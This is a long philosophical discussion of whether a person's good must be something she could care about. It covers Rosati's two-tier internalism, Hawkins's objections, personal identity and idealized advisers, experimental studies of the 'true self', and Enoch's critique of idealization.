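People use judgments about their own good to decide what to do. It would be puzzling if someone sincerely judged that a career was good for her but felt no pull toward it. Rosati takes this action-guiding role as a sign that a person's good must be something she can care about. A distinction that Hawkins draws, following Stephen Darwall, reveals a gap in this inference. Judgment internalism is the claim that sincere value judgments motivate, while existence internalism is the claim that what is actually good for a person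 must have some connection with her psychology. If judgment internalism is true, people will be moved by anything they believe to be good for them, even when they are wrong. Maud's belief that self-denial is good for her would move her toward it even if it were ruining her life. One could add that a person can in principle come to believe any truth about her good and would then care about it, but it might take hypnosis to make her believe it.

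Another argument concerns what it is for something to be good for someone. Being good for Nora differs from being good in general and from being good for her relative, and a tie to what Nora can care about would explain the difference. But other ties could explain it too. Sunlight is good for a tomato plant, which cares about nothing, because of the kind of thing the plant is and how it grows. Someone who thinks that friendship is good for people whatever they want can likewise say that it is good for Nora because of the kind of creature she is. Rosati could answer that a person, unlike a plant, has a view of how her life is going. This makes caring a natural candidate for the tie, but it doesn't rule out the others.

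The argument from justification concerns how anyone could support a claim about another person's good. Suppose that Nora would be indifferent to the years of care under every set of conditions that she respects. Someone who still insists that they would be good for her seems to have no way left to support the claim. But he may still have evidence, just none that would persuade Nora. A geologist can have excellent evidence for the age of a rock even if his listener rejects every method of dating rocks. To establish internalism, the argument needs the premise that only a person's own concerns can be evidence of what is good for her, which an opponent of internalism has no reason to grant.

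Rosati also appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can". If a thing's being good for Nora implies that she ought to care about it, she must be able to care about it. A case that Hawkins discusses casts doubt on the step from "good" to "ought to care". A man is so depressed that he cannot respond positively to anything, and his family is trying to get him into treatment. Hawkins holds that he has a reason to try to end his depression whether or not he realizes it, and that those who love him should help precisely because he can't appreciate his situation. His family, who can respond to what would be good for him, therefore ought to do so. The principle also doesn't specify how a person must be able to care, so the hypnotist objection applies to this argument too.

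The argument from autonomy is the most useful for Rosati, because it supports a role for the person's own endorsement. People govern their lives by what they value, and a good that someone could never accept from any standpoint she respects could only be forced on her. A hypnotized person cares about what the hypnotist tells her to care about, but she isn't governing herself, so the argument separates two-tier from simple internalism. The argument's weakness is that autonomy may limit what others may do to a person without limiting what is good for her. A doctor who respects a patient's refusal of a blood transfusion can still think it would do him good. Rosati could fairly reply that the transfusion is only a means to something the patient does value, such as staying alive, and that her claim is about ends. But someone who believes that knowledge or friendship is good for everyone can also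 leave a person free to refuse these ends and still think she is worse off for refusing them.

### Whether any theory can meet the requirement

Sarch goes further and argues that two-tier internalism is false because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it. A substantive theory specifies what is good for people or how to find that out, whereas Rosati's requirement only limits what such a theory may count as good. We can assess Sarch's claim by checking whether some particular theories are consistent with two-tier internalism.

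Hedonism, on which only pleasure is intrinsically good for anyone, can meet the requirement in Maud's case, even though no description of the pleasures themselves would tempt her as she actually is. She may well care what she would want if she knew all the facts about pleasure, since she expects them to support her belief about the devil. If they don't, her informed self will probably want some pleasure for her, and both conditions will hold. But suppose Maud believes that worldly knowledge corrupts people, and respects only what she would want in a state of grace, where she would renounce pleasure altogether. Hedonism still implies that pleasure is good for her, so it conflicts with the requirement unless this Maud must be overlooking some fact or reasoning badly.

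The full-information accounts have the same difficulty with Nora, who thinks clearly and doesn't care about the wishes of an adviser whose feelings she has no desire to share. A theory on which knowledge is good for everybody will also conflict with the requirement if somebody cares only about standpoints from which she would want no knowledge for herself. One imaginable person is enough to produce the conflict, because the requirement is a necessary condition and so allows no exceptions.

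Hawkins turns this into a general argument. She reads two-tier internalism as assuming that under some set of ideal conditions, agents reliably want what is really good for their actual selves, and that all people, when thinking clearly, regard those same conditions as authoritative. She thinks that most people would accept some description of better conditions for judging their good, but not all the same one. Many people also grant authority to judgments that are made without full information or are irrational in some way, and it isn't easy to talk them out of it. So even if a perfect standpoint existed, some people would not respect it.

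Hawkins's example is Miserable Martha, an artist who has regular bouts of serious depression and believes, correctly, that they improve her work. Medication would end the depressions and slightly alter her personality. She would be far less creative, but she could have healthy relationships that are impossible for her now and succeed in other pursuits she would find as gratifying. Hawkins stipulates that this is the best life open to Martha. Even when Martha isn't depressed and knows what that life would contain, it may not attract her, especially if she can't identify with the person she would become. Hawkins thinks Martha's indifference to what her idealized self would want shouldn't count against a theory that recommends the medication.

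Hawkins's argument depends on requiring the same ideal conditions for everyone. But Rosati's requirement, as stated, can be read as letting each person's good depend on an idealization that she herself respects. On one such theory, a person's good is whatever she would want for her actual self under the idealization she most respects when she is thinking clearly. This theory satisfies both conditions automatically. It doesn't list any goods, but neither does Railton's, which philosophers treat as a substantive theory. Sarch's claim therefore seems too strong. It is more plausible if limited to theories that settle the goods, or the idealization, in advance and for everyone.

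Escaping the objection in this way implies that self-denial is good for Maud if she most respects what she would want in a state of grace. She could be wrong about what she would want from that standpoint, but not about the standpoint itself. Hawkins would reject such a theory because she thinks a person may miss truths about their own good even from the standpoint they favor most. Rosati could reply that this begs the question, since internalists dispute that there are such truths. But many people who are drawn to Railton's remark about alienation also think that Maud is missing something, and two-tier internalism gives them no way to say so once her standards of judgment are odd enough.

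Hawkins also doubts, as she admits few others do, that any conditions a real human being could occupy would reveal all the truths about that person's good, so even a fully informed and fully rational agent might not be trustworthy. Sobel's example of an adviser who has lost sight of the worth of ordinary lives is one reason to agree. If no such conditions exist, a theory of well-being can't be required to match them. This objection, too, is stronger against the assumption that the ideal conditions must be infallible than against Rosati's own two conditions, which concern only what the person would care about.

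### A response while the good is there

Hawkins proposes an alternative that doesn't use an adviser. It starts by distinguishing goods that are already part of a person's life from goods that could become part of it. When people discuss whether an idealized self's wishes would move someone, they are usually thinking of choices, which are about possible goods. Hawkins thinks internalism is true of the goods a person already has and false of possible goods.

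Hawkins considers Samia, who writes for a newspaper only because it is her job. Writing gives her no pleasure, leaves her depressed and drained, and seems to her to have no value. Hawkins finds it very hard to believe that writing is intrinsically good for Samia now. The case suggests that a thing is intrinsically good for a person at a time only if she responds positively to it at that time. For Hawkins, a positive response can be a sensation, a feeling or a favorable judgment, as long as it is at least partly conscious.

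This simple version needs two corrections. A long marriage can be good for someone during hours when she isn't thinking about it, so an ongoing attitude that regularly shows itself in positive responses has to be enough. And many philosophers believe that something can benefit a person without her ever learning of it, for instance when something she wants happens far away. Hawkins's final formulation covers both cases. If the person is aware of the thing, she must respond positively to it or have an ongoing positive engagement with it. If she is unaware of it, it must be true that she would have responded positively had she been aware of it then. The test changes the actual person only by making her aware of the thing. It gives her no new capacities for feeling, so she can't come to feel the tenderness that the adviser acquired.

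Hawkins finds implicit support for this constraint among theorists who disagree about nearly everything else. Pleasure easily meets it if pleasure is a sensation that people involuntarily welcome while they have it. Guy Fletcher objected that on some views the welcoming is already part of pleasure, so a person would have to welcome her own welcoming. Hawkins answers that hedonists who hold such a view could adjust the constraint to cover mental states that already include a positive response. Desire theorists also seem to accept something like her constraint, since they have long worried about people who get what they wanted and then see no value in it. Informed desires appealed partly because they would disappoint people less often. Hawkins thinks that an informed self may still choose something that the actual person never finds any value in, and she suspects that supporters and critics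 of full-information accounts disagree only about how likely this is. She says both sides would count it against the theory.

The constraint doesn't apply in the same way to choices. A woman named Maria has the talent to become an excellent writer and would thrive as one if she got through the excruciating first years. Hawkins says that persevering is good for Maria as a means, because it leads to things she will respond to later. Whether a choice is good depends on how much intrinsic good and bad the rest of the person's life would contain if she made it. She may not find the choice attractive beforehand, even when she knows what it would lead to. So Hawkins accepts that Martha might be unmoved by the truth about her best life, but holds that taking the medication can still be good for her because she would respond to the goods that followed.

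Hawkins's view gives a different answer from Rosati's in Nora's case. Nora's present indifference doesn't prevent the years of care from being a good choice. If she would come to love the work after a year at the bedside, and the rest of her life would be better for it, she has reason to choose it now, whatever she thinks of tenderness. If she would be bored and short-tempered to the end, the care would never be intrinsically good for her. Hawkins thus keeps Railton's idea that a person's good must engage her, but requires it to do so only when she has it.

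Hawkins's constraint, however, brings back the problem of the hypnotist. If he gave Nora a lasting love of bedside care, she would respond positively to that care every day, and the constraint would allow it to be intrinsically good for her. On an additive theory such as Hawkins's, where a good life has a large surplus of intrinsic goods, visiting the hypnotist might even be Nora's best choice. Hawkins can point out that her constraint is only a necessary condition, so a full theory could discount responses that come from hypnosis. But Martha's medication also changes what she responds to, and Hawkins counts the results as real goods. A theory that accepts the medication and rejects the hypnosis needs an account of which ways of coming to care are acceptable. Rosati has the beginnings of one, since Nora can reject the hypnotist while thinking clearly, but Martha can reject the medication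 in the same way.

Hawkins concedes that two-tier internalism is very difficult to refute directly as a constraint on goods a person already has, because it is hard to know in any particular case whether the person meets it. She argues instead that the constraint is not needed for such goods. No adviser's verdict could convince Hawkins that writing is intrinsically good for Samia while Samia is utterly indifferent to it. And when a person does respond to what she has, an indirect link through an adviser seems unnecessary. This argument is persuasive about Samia but less so about the woman under hypnosis, who responds as warmly as anyone could. People may still want to know whether she would have cared for this life if she had been left to think.

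### Goods that a person cannot care about

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people regardless of their attitudes. On the traditional version, a person may be unable to care about her own good under any conditions she respects. Hawkins accepts that this conflict with internalism does not refute objective-list theories, since most of their defenders explicitly reject internalism.

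The case for rejecting the requirement is strongest where the inability to care seems to be part of the person's misfortune. Imagine a man who, because of an injury at birth, has never been able to care about anyone, and whom no treatment could help. His colleagues like him and would gladly be his friends. An objective-list theorist can say that friendship would be good for him and that his injury prevents him from seeing it. Internalists seem to have to say that friendship is no part of his good, which makes it harder to explain what the injury has deprived him of.

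Hawkins's discussion of depression suggests an answer. She says that if a depressed person cannot respond to her family's love, it isn't benefiting her at present, though her family has good reasons to keep offering it. Depression is bad partly because it narrows a person's evaluative connections to the world. An internalist could say the same about the injured man. He is badly off because he has lost the capacity for a kind of good, and this can be true even if his colleagues' friendliness does nothing for him as he is. Hawkins relies on future recovery to explain what is good for a depressed person, and the injured man will not recover. But the internalist can still compare his condition with how he would have been without the injury, and say that he is worse off.

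Neither side seems likely to convince the other with cases like this. Dale Dorsey has argued that philosophers shouldn't accept internalism merely because it is intuitive, since many intuitions count against it. Hawkins thinks he overstates the point, because people who find internalism compelling are rarely impressed by the supposed counterexamples, but she concludes that the two sides may have conflicting intuitions that no argument can reconcile. The disagreement has narrowed somewhat, though. Shelly Kagan found it unappealing that a person with the right objective goods could be extremely well off while "utterly miserable". He considered a view on which objective goods improve a life only if the person enjoys them. On that view, the injured man's colleagues do not yet benefit him, but what makes friendship worth having still doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

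Kagan's view also shows that someone can accept Railton's thought about alienation without accepting two-tier internalism. A person who enjoys her friendships is not alienated from them, even if the theory makes no reference to an idealized version of her. Two-tier internalism further assumes that a person's good depends on what she would care about under better conditions of reflection. Those who already define a person's good by her informed desires will find this assumption natural, but Kagan's view does not need it.

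### Several advisers who pass

For those who do want an adviser, the requirement may not determine which one. Rosati admitted that more than one set of idealized conditions could pass her test, and that the choice among them might therefore depend on a person's ideals. Suppose that Nora has always wanted to see things as they are, without sentiment, but has sometimes wished she were kinder. When she is thinking clearly, she cares both about what she would want with all the facts and her present temperament, and about what she would want if she could feel what her relative feels. Both advisers satisfy two-tier internalism, but the unsentimental one wants her to have the career, and the tender one wants her to learn to give the care.

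Nora is then in the same position as Sally with her two advisers, and has to fall back on her ideals. Her ideals would determine which idealization fixes her good, as well as supplying material for an adviser to work with. Hawkins's observation that Martha and Maud respect different conditions of judgment also suggests this, although Hawkins uses it as an objection.

This tentatively drew Rosati toward antirealism about a person's good, the view that there may be no fact about what is good for someone independent of the ideals by which that person chooses a standpoint. Railton had hoped to defend realism, and his view remains plausible for Lonnie, because every idealization that Lonnie could respect would tell him to avoid the milk. An antirealist can accept this and say that the matter looks so objective because Lonnie's possible advisers agree. When the advisers disagree, as Nora's do,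 a realist must either say which is right or accept that her good is partly indeterminate.

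## How much improvement a person can undergo and remain the same person

When Nora's possible advisers disagree, she might try to rule out the tender one by arguing that this adviser is a different person, whose wishes don't decide what is good for Nora. A defender of full-information accounts might answer that the adviser is Nora herself, only better informed, and that Nora would be foolish to ignore her own opinion. Both Nora and the defender assume that the adviser's authority depends on whether she is Nora.

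### Two meanings of "a different person"

The phrase "a different person" can mean someone whose character has changed, such as a friend back from a year abroad, or another individual, as when a witness says that the woman at the window was a different person from the woman at the door. Philosophers say that the friend has lost some of her qualitative identity with her earlier self, and that the two women lack numerical identity, which is being one and the same individual. Qualitative identity comes in degrees. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two poodles have more of it than a poodle and a Great Dane. Numerical identity holds only between a thing and itself, so twins alike in every trait would still be two people. The friend is still the same individual after her year abroad, and she still owes whatever she owed before she left.

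In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) thinks philosophers sometimes confuse the qualities essential to someone's sense of who he is with whatever makes him the same person over time. He gives the example of a man in an identity crisis, who may say he no longer knows who he is, though neither he nor anyone else doubts that he is the same man. Nora's bluntness could likewise be central to her sense of herself even if she would still be the same person without it.

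Rosati's objection to the adviser's authority requires only that the adviser differ from Nora in character, so it would apply even if the two were numerically identical. But the objection might be stronger if the adviser were someone else, and her being Nora might answer it.

### Whether an imagined adviser can be Nora

Most philosophical work on personal identity compares a person at one time with a person at another. Nora's adviser, however, belongs to a history that might have occurred, not to Nora's future, because the idealization never happens. The same is true of the Nora who would have hated Latin if she had taken it at school.

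Saul Kripke, in his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*, took this kind of talk at face value. People who say that Richard Nixon might have lost the 1968 election are talking about Nixon. They stipulate that he loses, without searching another possible world for a man who looks like him. Kripke nevertheless thought that a person has some features essentially, including her origin. He argued that Queen Elizabeth II, for example, could not have had different parents, so having the same origin is necessary for being the same person. If it is also sufficient, as some philosophers have added, then anyone who grew from the same egg and sperm as Nora is Nora, however much she has learned and however tender she has become. But Nora may have other essential features. If she is essentially human, an adviser who has changed too much to count as human can't be her.

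David Lewis's counterpart theory, first published in 1968, uses similarity to determine what a person could have been like. Lewis held that each person exists in only one possible world. On his account, "Nora could have been tender" is true if some other world contains a tender counterpart of Nora, someone who resembles her closely in important respects and more closely than anyone else in that world does. Which respects are important depends on the conversation. A tender woman with the same parents as Nora is an obvious counterpart when people are discussing Nora's ancestry, but may not be one when they are discussing her temperament.

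Kripke objected that this theory changes the subject. Hubert Humphrey, who lost to Nixon, might wish that he had won, but he could hardly care whether somebody like him won in another world. Lewis answered that Humphrey himself might have won, and that his counterpart's victory makes this true. Lewis could likewise say that Nora herself would want certain things if she were fully informed, and that a counterpart's wants make this true. So full-information accounts can survive on either theory.

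Neither theory helps Nora or her opponent, though. On Lewis's theory, no adviser is numerically identical to Nora, including the one who merely knows that the job would ruin her health. Nora is eager to hear from that adviser, so "That woman isn't me" can't explain why she rejects the tender one. On Kripke's view, "she is you" is true of the tender adviser, but it is equally true of a Nora whom a hypnotist has made long to polish his shoes.

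### Whether Nora would survive the improvements

Railton suggested reaching the adviser by a long series of small corrections. This makes the adviser the end of an alternative history, in which a woman lives exactly Nora's life up to today and then begins to improve. Few people would deny that the woman at the start of this history is Nora. Whether the woman at the end is still Nora depends on what makes someone the same person over time, and the main accounts of this can be compared by applying them to three advisers. The first learns only facts, such as the effect of the job on her health. The second also gains empathy. The third has a vastly enlarged mind, which may be needed to appreciate every life open to Nora. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pictured such an adviser as a self the size of a galaxy.

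On biological accounts, such as Eric Olson's, a person is a living human organism and persists as long as it stays alive. Learning facts or gaining empathy doesn't end a life, so two of the three advisers are clearly Nora. The enlarged adviser is Nora if doctors gradually extended her living brain. If they copied her memories onto a computer, the computer is not Nora because it is not the same organism. Character makes no difference on these accounts, so Nora would survive a change from kindness to cruelty, and she would also survive a permanent coma.

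Psychological accounts of personal identity descend from John Locke, who tied identity to memory. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), set out the version that most later philosophers discuss. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between two stages of a life, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a desire or a trait. It comes in degrees, and Parfit called it strong if the number of links over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the life of nearly every actual person. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. On the usual version, a person survives as long as the chain is unbroken, has the right kind of cause, and doesn't split into two.

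The adviser who learns only facts easily passes this test. The empathetic adviser probably passes too, since she remembers Nora's life and keeps most of her aims. If the enlarged mind formed overnight and dropped most of what Nora cared about, the chain would break, but a slower change with the same outcome could preserve it. Counting links is also an odd measure, because a mind that kept all of Nora's memories and added a trillion others would have lost no links to her, even if her childhood mattered as little to it as one afternoon in a waiting room matters to her.

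Velleman describes the link between past and future selves differently. A person's past selves are those whose experiences she can remember from the inside, and her future selves are those who will later draw on what she now anticipates or plans. In the imagined history, even the enlarged adviser could remember one of Nora's evenings as "I was tired and wanted to go home." But the adviser will never exist, and so can't draw on anything the actual Nora plans. Nora can look forward to being herself next year in a way that she can't look forward to being her adviser, which may help explain why the adviser seems remote even when the two are very alike.

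Marya Schechtman's narrative account in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) separates the question of which later individual is the same person from the question of which actions, experiences and traits are a person's own. She thought most of our practical concerns rest on the second question. On her view, a trait is a person's own to the extent that it fits the story by which she understands her life, as long as that story is intelligible and roughly true. News about the job fits easily into Nora's story. Tenderness can fit too, if the adviser can tell how imagining the relative's life changed her. It is harder to see what story the enlarged mind could tell, because a life story depends partly on having lived one life and missed others. An adviser who knew every life open to Nora from the inside might not regard any of them as especially hers.

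The narrative account comes closest to the complaint about alienation, but it depends on who tells the story. The tender adviser may describe how she stopped being cold. Nora may describe the same events as a woman going soft and giving up her work. Both stories make sense and fit the facts. The account would have to give one teller priority, and Nora and her adviser disagree about which one.

### Losing ten percent at a time

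An adviser can grow distant from Nora gradually, without any single improvement making a sharp break. Suppose each improvement preserves 90 percent of Nora's remaining original concerns. After *n* improvements, the adviser has 0.9 to the power of *n* of her original concerns. That is 90 percent after one improvement, 81 percent after two, about 73 percent after three, 53 percent after six and 48 percent after seven.

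Each version of the adviser keeps nine tenths of Nora's concerns that remained in the version before her, so the chain of continuity is unbroken. But the seventh version has fewer than half of Nora's current concerns, so if half is the threshold for strong connectedness, Nora is strongly connected to the sixth version but not to the seventh. About 12 percent of her concerns are left after twenty improvements, and fewer than 1 percent after forty-four.

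The calculation simplifies a great deal:

- It counts concerns as if they were separate items of equal weight, and ignores memories, intentions and traits.
- It assumes that every improvement removes the same share of what is left and that no lost concern ever returns.
- It ignores new concerns, which could make the adviser more of a stranger than the percentages suggest.
- It borrows Parfit's figure of one half, which he proposed for links over a day, and applies it to concerns over a whole idealization.

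How quickly connectedness falls depends on the assumptions. If each improvement preserved 95 percent of Nora's concerns, the share of her original concerns that remained would drop below half at the fourteenth step, and if it preserved 99 percent, at the sixty-ninth. If later improvements replaced only concerns that earlier ones had introduced, the share would stay at 90 percent however long the process lasted. Idealization therefore need not end in a stranger, but checking each step for continuity can't establish whether it does.

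The equal weights are probably the least realistic assumption. Nora's tender adviser might keep ninety-five of her hundred concerns, including her taste in music and her loyalty to old friends, and differ from her only about how much other people's feelings should count, which is enough for them to disagree about the career. Another adviser might lose half of Nora's minor interests but still agree with her about every important choice. Whether Nora has reason to listen seems to depend more on which concerns the adviser keeps than on how many. Some later proposals therefore depend on whether the person would endorse each change.

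### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit went further and denied that identity is what matters in survival. He imagined surgeons dividing his brain and transplanting each half into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be Parfit, because then they would be the same person as each other, and there is no good reason to pick one. So on the usual view Parfit no longer exists. Yet his relation to each of them contains everything that ordinary survival contains. If only one half had survived, he would have lived, and Parfit thought that two successful transplants could hardly be as bad as death. He concluded that people have reason to care about psychological connectedness and continuity for their own sake, and that identity usually accompanies them but adds nothing.

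Many philosophers resist this conclusion, for instance because they think concern for one's own future is concern for oneself and can't be transferred to two successors. But even someone who thinks identity matters a great deal for survival can ask whether it matters for advice.

One of Parfit's own cases raises a problem for the claim that the adviser has authority because she is Nora. A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will change his mind, so he signs a document that gives the land away and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. If he later asks her to, she is to regard him as only his "corrupted later self." Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, points out that Parfit does not claim that the two men are numerically different, although philosophers often cite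 the story for that view. Suppose they are the same man. The young man can still deny that the older man's wishes are a guide to what he should want now, and he may well be right if comfort has merely made the older man selfish. The older man's greater knowledge of what happens to landowners does little to make his wishes a better guide.

Illness raises a similar problem. In *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024), Andrew Franklin-Hall describes Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and lives contentedly in a care home. He walks around half dressed and doesn't mind having no privacy, though he used to think propriety and privacy were essential to dignity. Some philosophers would say that severe dementia leaves a numerically different individual. Franklin-Hall doesn't try to settle this, because someone can lose a former value but keep enough of his memory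 and personality that it would be hard to deny he is the same person. Even if he is, it is an open question whether his old or present values determine what is good for him.

Franklin-Hall answers that a former value still counts unless the person has revised it, which requires that he still understand what he used to value and why. If Mr. Amato can no longer do this, his concern for privacy remains his last real verdict. This distinction is also useful for idealized advisers, though Franklin-Hall is not writing about them. It separates an adviser who understands why Nora values bluntness but has come to disagree from one who can no longer see why anybody valued it. Sobel's adviser, who can no longer appreciate ordinary lives, is like Mr. Amato in this respect, though each is the same person as before on any biological account. Even a real revision gives the adviser a claim to speak only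 about the adviser's own good, because Nora hasn't revised anything.

An adviser who isn't Nora can still have some authority over her, since patients have good reason to listen to their doctors. But a doctor's advice is evidence about what is good for the patient, whereas on a full-information account, something is good for Nora because her adviser wants it for her. Perhaps only Nora herself could have that kind of authority.

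A thought experiment about an exact duplicate of Nora also casts doubt on this. A machine produces a second woman with all of Nora's traits, concerns and apparent memories. The duplicate learns that the job would ruin the health of anyone with Nora's constitution, and considers Nora's position as if she were about to take it over. She would want Nora to refuse the job, for the same reasons as Nora's own adviser. A defender of identity can insist that the duplicate only predicts what is good for Nora, while Nora's own adviser determines it. But if the two advisers agree about everything, it is hard to see why Nora should care which one she hears from. Both are worth hearing because they started from her concerns and kept the ones that bear on the choice.

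Identity might still affect how well the adviser treats Nora. People usually care about themselves in a way they don't care about others, and the version of the definition in which the adviser is about to take Nora's place relies on this. But this concern depends on who the adviser believes she is, and the duplicate could have it if she believed she would wake up as Nora. Parfit also thought it could be rational to care less about one's future when one's psychological connections to it are weaker. If so, an enlarged adviser who shared 1 percent of Nora's concerns might rationally care about her only a little, even if the chain between them were unbroken and they were the same person.

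### How people judge changed characters

Philosophers often rely on their own reactions to stories like these, and psychologists have tested how other people react. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online studies with American participants. In one, 148 people read about Jim, who receives replacement brain tissue after a car accident. They rated the claim that the patient was still Jim on a scale from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when his mind was unchanged, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience. In another study, 209 participants judged how much a person would change, from 0 to 100 percent, after taking a pill that removed one trait. The average was 61 percent for losing a moral trait and 39 percent for losing a memory.

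The last study is the most relevant to Nora because it includes traits that a person gains. Strohminger and Nichols asked 79 people to imagine meeting a friend after forty years and to rate how much each change on a list affected his "true self." Participants rated becoming empathetic at 58 percent, becoming better at planning ahead at 39 percent, and knowing the meaning of more words at 34 percent. These changes are rough stand-ins for the empathy, reasoning and information that idealization adds. The ratings suggest that people see new empathy as a deeper change than new knowledge, which fits Rosati's emphasis on emotional capacities. But the ratings varied widely between participants, and learning some words is a very small improvement compared with learning everything about one's possible lives.

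Tobia tested whether it matters if the change is for the better. He based his story on Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose friends reportedly said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his brain in 1848. Half of Tobia's 140 participants read about a kind man who became cruel, and the other half about a cruel man who became kind. They then rated which of two imaginary speakers they agreed with, from 1 (he was the same person) to 7 (the original man no longer existed). The average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind. The standardized difference between the groups (Cohen's *d*) was 0.36, on a measure where psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. In a second experiment, also with 140 people, Tobia compared Parfit's Russian with a man who moves toward socialism instead of away from it, and the difference was 0.40. All four averages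 were on the "same person" side of the scale.

Taken at face value, this favors the defender of full-information accounts, since idealization is supposed to improve people. In Tobia's literary example, Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon*, an operation makes Charlie Gordon, who has an intellectual disability, exceptionally intelligent, and readers tend to see him as the same man. When his intelligence fades, some see the decline as a kind of death, although Charlie at the end closely resembles Charlie at the beginning. Tobia adds that the operation also makes Charlie more selfish and cruel, and that Charlie's own view of the change may differ from an onlooker's.

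But relying on this effect would be circular. If people judge that someone remains the same person partly because they think the change is an improvement, they must first decide what counts as an improvement. Nora sees no merit in tenderness, so she will not find it as easy to see the tender adviser as herself as someone who admires tenderness would. Tobia poses a related dilemma. If the direction of a change is irrelevant to personal identity, people's reactions to these stories are poor evidence about identity. If direction does matter, identity itself depends partly on values and can't be a neutral basis for judging them.

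Later studies have mostly confirmed that these effects exist. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of Strohminger and Nichols's work, by Feldman and Wong (2025), and records it as successful. Another entry, FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, covers a 2025 replication by Lee and Feldman, which again found that people see morally good changes as closer to someone's true self than bad ones. The effect was smaller than in the original research, with a partial eta squared (a measure of how much of the variation a factor accounts for) of 0.20 instead of 0.39. In *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, Tobia found that the direction of a change also affects judgments about ethical questions in neuroscience. In a *Neuroethics* symposium on that paper, Jennifer Rowe suggested that people might be more willing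 to see the new Gage as the old one if he consciously embraced his new character. This may be true, but Nora's tender adviser already embraces her tenderness, and Nora is the one who objects.

The more serious challenge is about what participants mean by "the same person." In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues repeated Tobia's first experiment and also asked how many people the story described, leaving out the two speakers and the doctors. Of 301 participants, they excluded those who counted three or more people and analyzed the remaining 268. The effect of direction appeared again, at 0.39. But 93 percent of those who read about an improvement, and 92 percent of those who read about a deterioration, counted only one person. Participants also agreed that the man after the accident was the same man who originally had the opposite character.

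Schwenkler and colleagues obtained a similar result with Jim's brain transplant, with 171 participants after exclusions. People were again less willing to call him "still Jim" if he had no conscience than if nothing had changed. The difference between having no conscience and having no memories was 0.29, about half the original 0.58, and was not statistically significant. With a sample of this size, that doesn't show that the original finding was wrong. In every version of the story, between 86 and 93 percent of participants counted one person, and the lowest figure was for the version in which Jim's mind was unchanged.

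Berniūnas and Dranseika (2016), in *Folk concepts of person and identity*, had already raised this doubt about earlier research on memory. They used Lithuanian, which has separate phrases for being the same individual (*tas pats*) and being the same in kind or character (*toks pats*). When they made this distinction explicit, participants were more likely to agree that someone who had lost his memories was the same person.

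Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) argue in *The moral self and moral duties* that when people judge whether someone is still the same person, they are judging more than similarity. They reasoned that if a loved one merely seems different, people should feel the same duties toward her, but if she seems to be gone, their duties should change. In their first study, 290 participants imagined a scientist swapping the brains of someone close to them and a stranger. When asked which patient was their real loved one, 18 percent said neither if the patients' minds were otherwise unchanged, 32 percent if both had lost their memories, and 40 percent if both had lost their consciences. Participants then chose which patient, if either, would receive the only available cure, and more chose to save neither when both patients had lost their consciences than in the other two cases.

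This shows that moral change affects what people think they owe someone, but it doesn't show that they think the original person has ceased to exist. In the story, the patients who lost their consciences no longer care about the people they used to care about, and show no emotion when the scientist threatens to torture those people. A participant might be reluctant to save such a patient while still being quite sure he is the same person. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that evidence about duties may not settle the matter, and question whether similarity and numerical identity can be strictly separated.

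Knobe's *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* offers a way to understand the apparent contradiction. Some concepts can apply to a thing in one sense but not in a second sense that involves a value. Someone might say that a man who paints only for money is an artist by profession but not a true artist. Similarly, the man after the accident can obviously be Phineas, yet not be Phineas in a sense that depends on what Phineas stood for. If Nora is using words this way when she says the tender adviser isn't her, she may mean that the adviser has abandoned what Nora stands for. She can make this complaint about values while accepting that she and the adviser are the same woman.

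The experiments suggest that people who protest that an adviser is "not really her" are usually talking about character, especially moral character. They can't show whether the protest is justified. Strohminger (2018), in *Identity Is Essentially Moral*, argues that people's sense of identity works mainly to keep track of moral agents rather than to tell individuals apart. If that is right, these judgments are suited to deciding whether to go on trusting an old friend. But Nora has to decide whether someone else's concerns bear on her own good, and even an entirely trustworthy friend can want a life that would not suit Nora.

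Most of these studies also ask about changes in another person. Molouki and Bartels (2017) came closer to Nora's position by asking people which of their own features could change without breaking the continuity of the self. But people can dread a change they think they would survive, or hope for one they think would make them unrecognizable. To learn about authority, researchers would have to tell people what an altered version of themselves wants for them, and ask whether they consider it a reason to do anything. Even then, the answers would show what people take to be a reason, and people could be mistaken about that.

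## Proposals since 2005 to keep the adviser closer to the person

Nora wants a demanding career and sees no merit in tenderness, so an adviser who has become tender has little influence on her. One remedy is to change less of Nora when imagining her adviser. But deciding which changes to leave out requires knowing the purpose of the changes, and David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that most philosophers who idealize have no good explanation of that purpose.

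### Enoch's watch

Enoch's argument, as Sobel reports it, uses the example of someone who tells the time by his watch. He has good reason to maintain the watch, because the time doesn't depend on it and a well-maintained watch is more likely to be right. If the time were instead whatever his watch showed, even a watch with a dying battery would always be right, and he would have no such reason to maintain it.

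If there is an independent fact about what is good for Nora, more knowledge and better reasoning should help her detect it. On a full-information account, however, things are good for Nora because her adviser wants them for her. A defender of such an account can't say that idealization makes the adviser more accurate about Nora's good, since there is no independent fact to be accurate about. Railton's comparison of the adviser to a physicist studying uranium suggests that the adviser detects such a fact, but it also suggests that the adviser's wants are only evidence of what is good.

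Enoch argues that a theory based on informed desires needs more in its favor than sensible results, such as that bleach is bad to drink, because many possible theories would give the same results. He concludes that subjectivists, who hold that a person's attitudes make things good for her, face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on her actual desires, but these give absurd results. Informed desires give better results, but the obvious reason for preferring them assumes a standard of goodness that doesn't depend on desire.

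Enoch makes an exception for philosophers who admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that this exception covers several of the best-known theorists, including Brandt and Railton.

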